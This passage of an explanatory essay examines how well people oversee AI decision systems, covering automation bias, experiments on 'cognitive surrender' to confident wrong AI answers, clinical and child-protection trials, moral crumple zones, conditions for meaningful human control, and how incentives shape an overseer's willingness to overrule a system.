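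A doctor who never overrules the system keeps the accuracy at 90%, which the hospital would get without her. If she instead forms her own view of every case and always follows it, the final accuracy is her own. To do better than both, she has to recognize the cases where she should trust her own judgment over the system's. If she overruled it only in the 5 cases where she felt most sure, and was right in 4 of them, the final accuracy would be 93%.

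Counting cases also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 6 errors she caught were all dangerous discharges, and the 9 correct answers she overturned each led to an unnecessary night in hospital. Her overruling is then worthwhile if a dangerous discharge is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary night, and almost everyone would agree that it is. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its doctors catch and which they add before deciding that they should stop overruling.

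### Cognitive surrender

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and check it too little. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the broader term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops reasoning and adopts an AI's answer as their own. Using a calculator for one step of a problem isn't cognitive surrender, because the person is still working on the problem.

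The two Wharton School researchers gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation each time.

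In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people working alone, although around half of the AI's answers were wrong.

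The 79.8% figure may overstate how often people obeyed the AI. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give, so some participants who gave the same answer would have made that mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people who had the AI with people who didn't.

In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the AI, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for participants who weren't under time pressure. Under time pressure, frequent users of the AI were 71.3% accurate when it was right and 12.1% accurate when it was wrong. Time pressure did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. A hurried doctor might therefore do better with a good system than alone, but she would have little protection from its errors.

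In a third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But when the AI was wrong, they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without it. Since the same group got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell from this experiment which helped.

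Puzzles with a built-in trap are unlike most work, and an assistant that is wrong half the time is much worse than the tools a hospital would buy. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. A related study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and found that the AI's advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when they were paid for accuracy. The study leaves open whether the effect would be as strong with an AI that is usually right. Admitting ignorance is often the useful response for the doctor, because it gives her a reason to repeat the blood test.

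### Doctors, recruiters and caseworkers

Trials with doctors show similar effects on more realistic tasks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial did not test whether flawed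 advice is worse than none, because every physician could consult the AI.

Experienced people are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

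These researchers planted errors, so their results show what happens when a system fails, not how often it fails. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more favourable results from a randomised trial of a system for diagnosing lung tissue. AI assistance multiplied pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5, and they became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. That percentage is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often pathologists caught the AI's mistakes. A tool can help patients a great deal even if the people using it are poor at catching its mistakes.

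Whether the person adds anything depends on what we compare the person and AI together with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI. The analysis covered studies published up to June 2023, before most of the systems now in use were released. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI will leave fewer decisions that people can improve by overruling it.

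More recent medical trials partly fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians with and without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did improve with AI, whether it gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied widely. The evidence that AI helps doctors has become stronger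 since 2024, but there is still little evidence that doctors improve on the AI when they diagnose from written cases.

In hiring, experts often disagree about who the right candidate is, so the override calculation is harder to apply. Researchers can still measure whether people follow a machine's recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. People given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. An employer relying on these people to remove the bias would have got almost the same shortlist as from the AI alone.

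The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the child would later enter foster care. The workers didn't have to look at the score or follow it. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

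The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, because the score summed up a family's history, they were free to discuss what had changed and what the caller was now reporting. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical limits ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

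Judges who improve on an algorithm also seem to use information it lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often overrule algorithms and that a minority of them outperform the algorithms' recommendations. Researchers trained a model on additional facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. These facts improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for the unsuccessful ones.

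The doctor is well placed to overrule the system when she has seen something it has not, such as the man's grey face. If she sees only the record that the system has already analysed, her position is closer to that of the physicians who read written cases. She also decides alone. The social workers discussed each family with colleagues, and Grimon and Mills think this discussion may have been crucial.

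Lawmakers have seldom asked for evidence of this kind. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that people can't do what the policies require. He argued that such rules give false reassurance and help governments justify using faulty tools. He proposed instead that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that its form of human oversight works before putting its case to the public.

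The child-protection trial shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, but it also supports Green's proposal. Grimon and Mills know that oversight worked in that county because they tested it. A hospital that cited their trial to defend its own approval screen would be making the assumption that Green criticised.

### The moral crumple zone

If the man with chest pain goes home and dies, the doctor's name is on the discharge letter. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

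Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the reactor, when it was losing water. They had no direct reading of the water level and relied on a misleading indicator. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident on human error.

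In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software misclassified her, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

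Elish's argument allows for operator error, and this driver should have been watching the road. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them and then taking over in an instant. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. If a company relies on a person to do something so many people fail to do, it shares the blame when she fails.

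Operators don't always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had traced them to the software. Elish infers that crumple zones, where operators are blamed for a system's failures, are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

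The doctor deserves blame if she had time to look at the man and didn't bother. If she had 90 seconds and no way of knowing that the system relied on ambulances, blaming her would be unfair. It would also protect the designers who never tested for that rule and the managers who set her schedule. In that case, requiring her signature would have made it easier to blame someone after a death, but wouldn't have made the death less likely.

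### What would make the decision hers

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. They adapted them from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to cover people and machines working together:

- Tracking: what the people and machines do together must respond to the reasons of the people who should be in control, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
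- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose the doctor would want any patient who is grey and sweating to stay in hospital. The system doesn't use the man's colour because it isn't in the record. If she sees him, has time to think and can change the decision, his appearance affects what happens, so the hospital meets the tracking condition in his case. If she sees only his record and approves the decision, he goes home no matter how ill he looks, even though she still makes the final click.

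Tracing fails if the doctor doesn't know how the system goes wrong and the hospital director, who does know, assumes that whoever signs is responsible. The hospital could meet the condition without changing the doctor's role if the director understood the system's weaknesses and accepted responsibility for them. The implanted defibrillator can meet both conditions although nobody approves its shocks, because it responds to the heart rhythm that the cardiologist cares about, and she understands the device and chose its settings. Having the final decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

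A hospital that wants the doctor's decision to count needs more practical advice on organizing her work than the two conditions give. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may overrule the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, suffer no harm to their careers for overruling it, and have information about its confidence and limits when they decide.

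Time may be the hardest of these needs to meet, because the hospital probably bought the system to save time. The doctor has an average of 90 seconds per patient, so she can't spend six minutes checking each one. The hospital could have her spend that long on a quarter of her patients, chosen because the system is least confident about them or because she has noticed something that isn't in the record. It would then have to admit that the system is deciding most of the other cases.

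Explaining a recommendation in more detail doesn't always help a doctor judge it. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A long, fluent justification may therefore help the doctor less than one fact she can check. If the system gave "did not arrive by ambulance" as its main reason for rating a patient low risk, she would see at once that something was wrong.

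A clinician with the authority to refuse a recommendation must be able to choose options that the screen leaves out, such as waiting for another blood test. She must also be able to refuse at three in the morning when the ward is full. If refusing requires a bed that the hospital doesn't have, she can't actually refuse, even if the software gives her a button for it.

She also needs practice at deciding without help. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors used to AI assistance performed worse without it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that an overseer may gradually lose the ability to notice the system's errors, and argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI takes on more of the work. The chest-pain doctor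 could assess some patients before seeing any recommendation. This would also show the hospital how accurate she is alone, which it needs to know to judge whether her overrules are likely to help.

### What the overseer is rewarded for

The doctor learns from what happens after she agrees or disagrees with a recommendation. Suppose her managers reprimand her whenever she overrules a correct recommendation, but say nothing when she catches or approves a wrong one. Suppose also that a reprimand is a reward of −1, silence is 0, and she learns like the simple model-free system, with a learning rate of 0.2 and both options starting at a value of 0. After one reprimand the value of overruling falls to −0.20, and after a second to −0.36. If she then catches a dangerous error and hears nothing, the value rises only to about −0.29. Approving stays at 0, so she learns to approve everything, including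 the discharges she could have corrected.

Her managers may not intend this. If she admits a man against the system's advice and his tests are normal, the hospital's figures will include an unnecessary night. But she may never hear about it if she approves his discharge and he has a heart attack at home. Her unnecessary overrides are therefore easier to see than her mistaken approvals, so even a fair-minded manager will criticise them more often.

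A better scheme would give her the same credit for a correct final decision whether or not she agreed with the system. If she thought there was a 0.70 chance that the system was wrong about a patient, her expected credit would be 0.70 for overruling it and 0.30 for approving. Her best choice would be to overrule the system whenever she thought it more likely wrong than right, which is the break-even rule. The hospital could give dangerous discharges extra weight. For this to work, it would have to follow up a sample of the patients she approved for discharge as well as those she kept in.

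The third Wharton experiment gives some support to this approach, since people offered money and immediate feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often. But the experiment lasted for seven puzzles, and these participants still did worse with a faulty AI than with none. On Collins's account of learning, fairer rewards might also not be enough, because each click on "approve" would strengthen the habit of clicking it, whether or not the decision was right. After thousands of approvals, the doctor might need an interruption, such as having to record her own opinion first, before any incentive could affect her. No one has tested that prediction on doctors who approve a machine's recommendations.

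This holds even if the doctor is more than a reinforcement learner. She can notice that her managers punish disagreement and decide to disagree anyway, just as she refused to let an empty bed influence her. But a hospital that depends on her courage every night has a weak safeguard. Rewards can also undermine her independence without any punishment. The system's reward function penalizes using beds, and if the hospital also judges her by how many she keeps free, she will tend to make the same mistakes as the system she is supposed to check.
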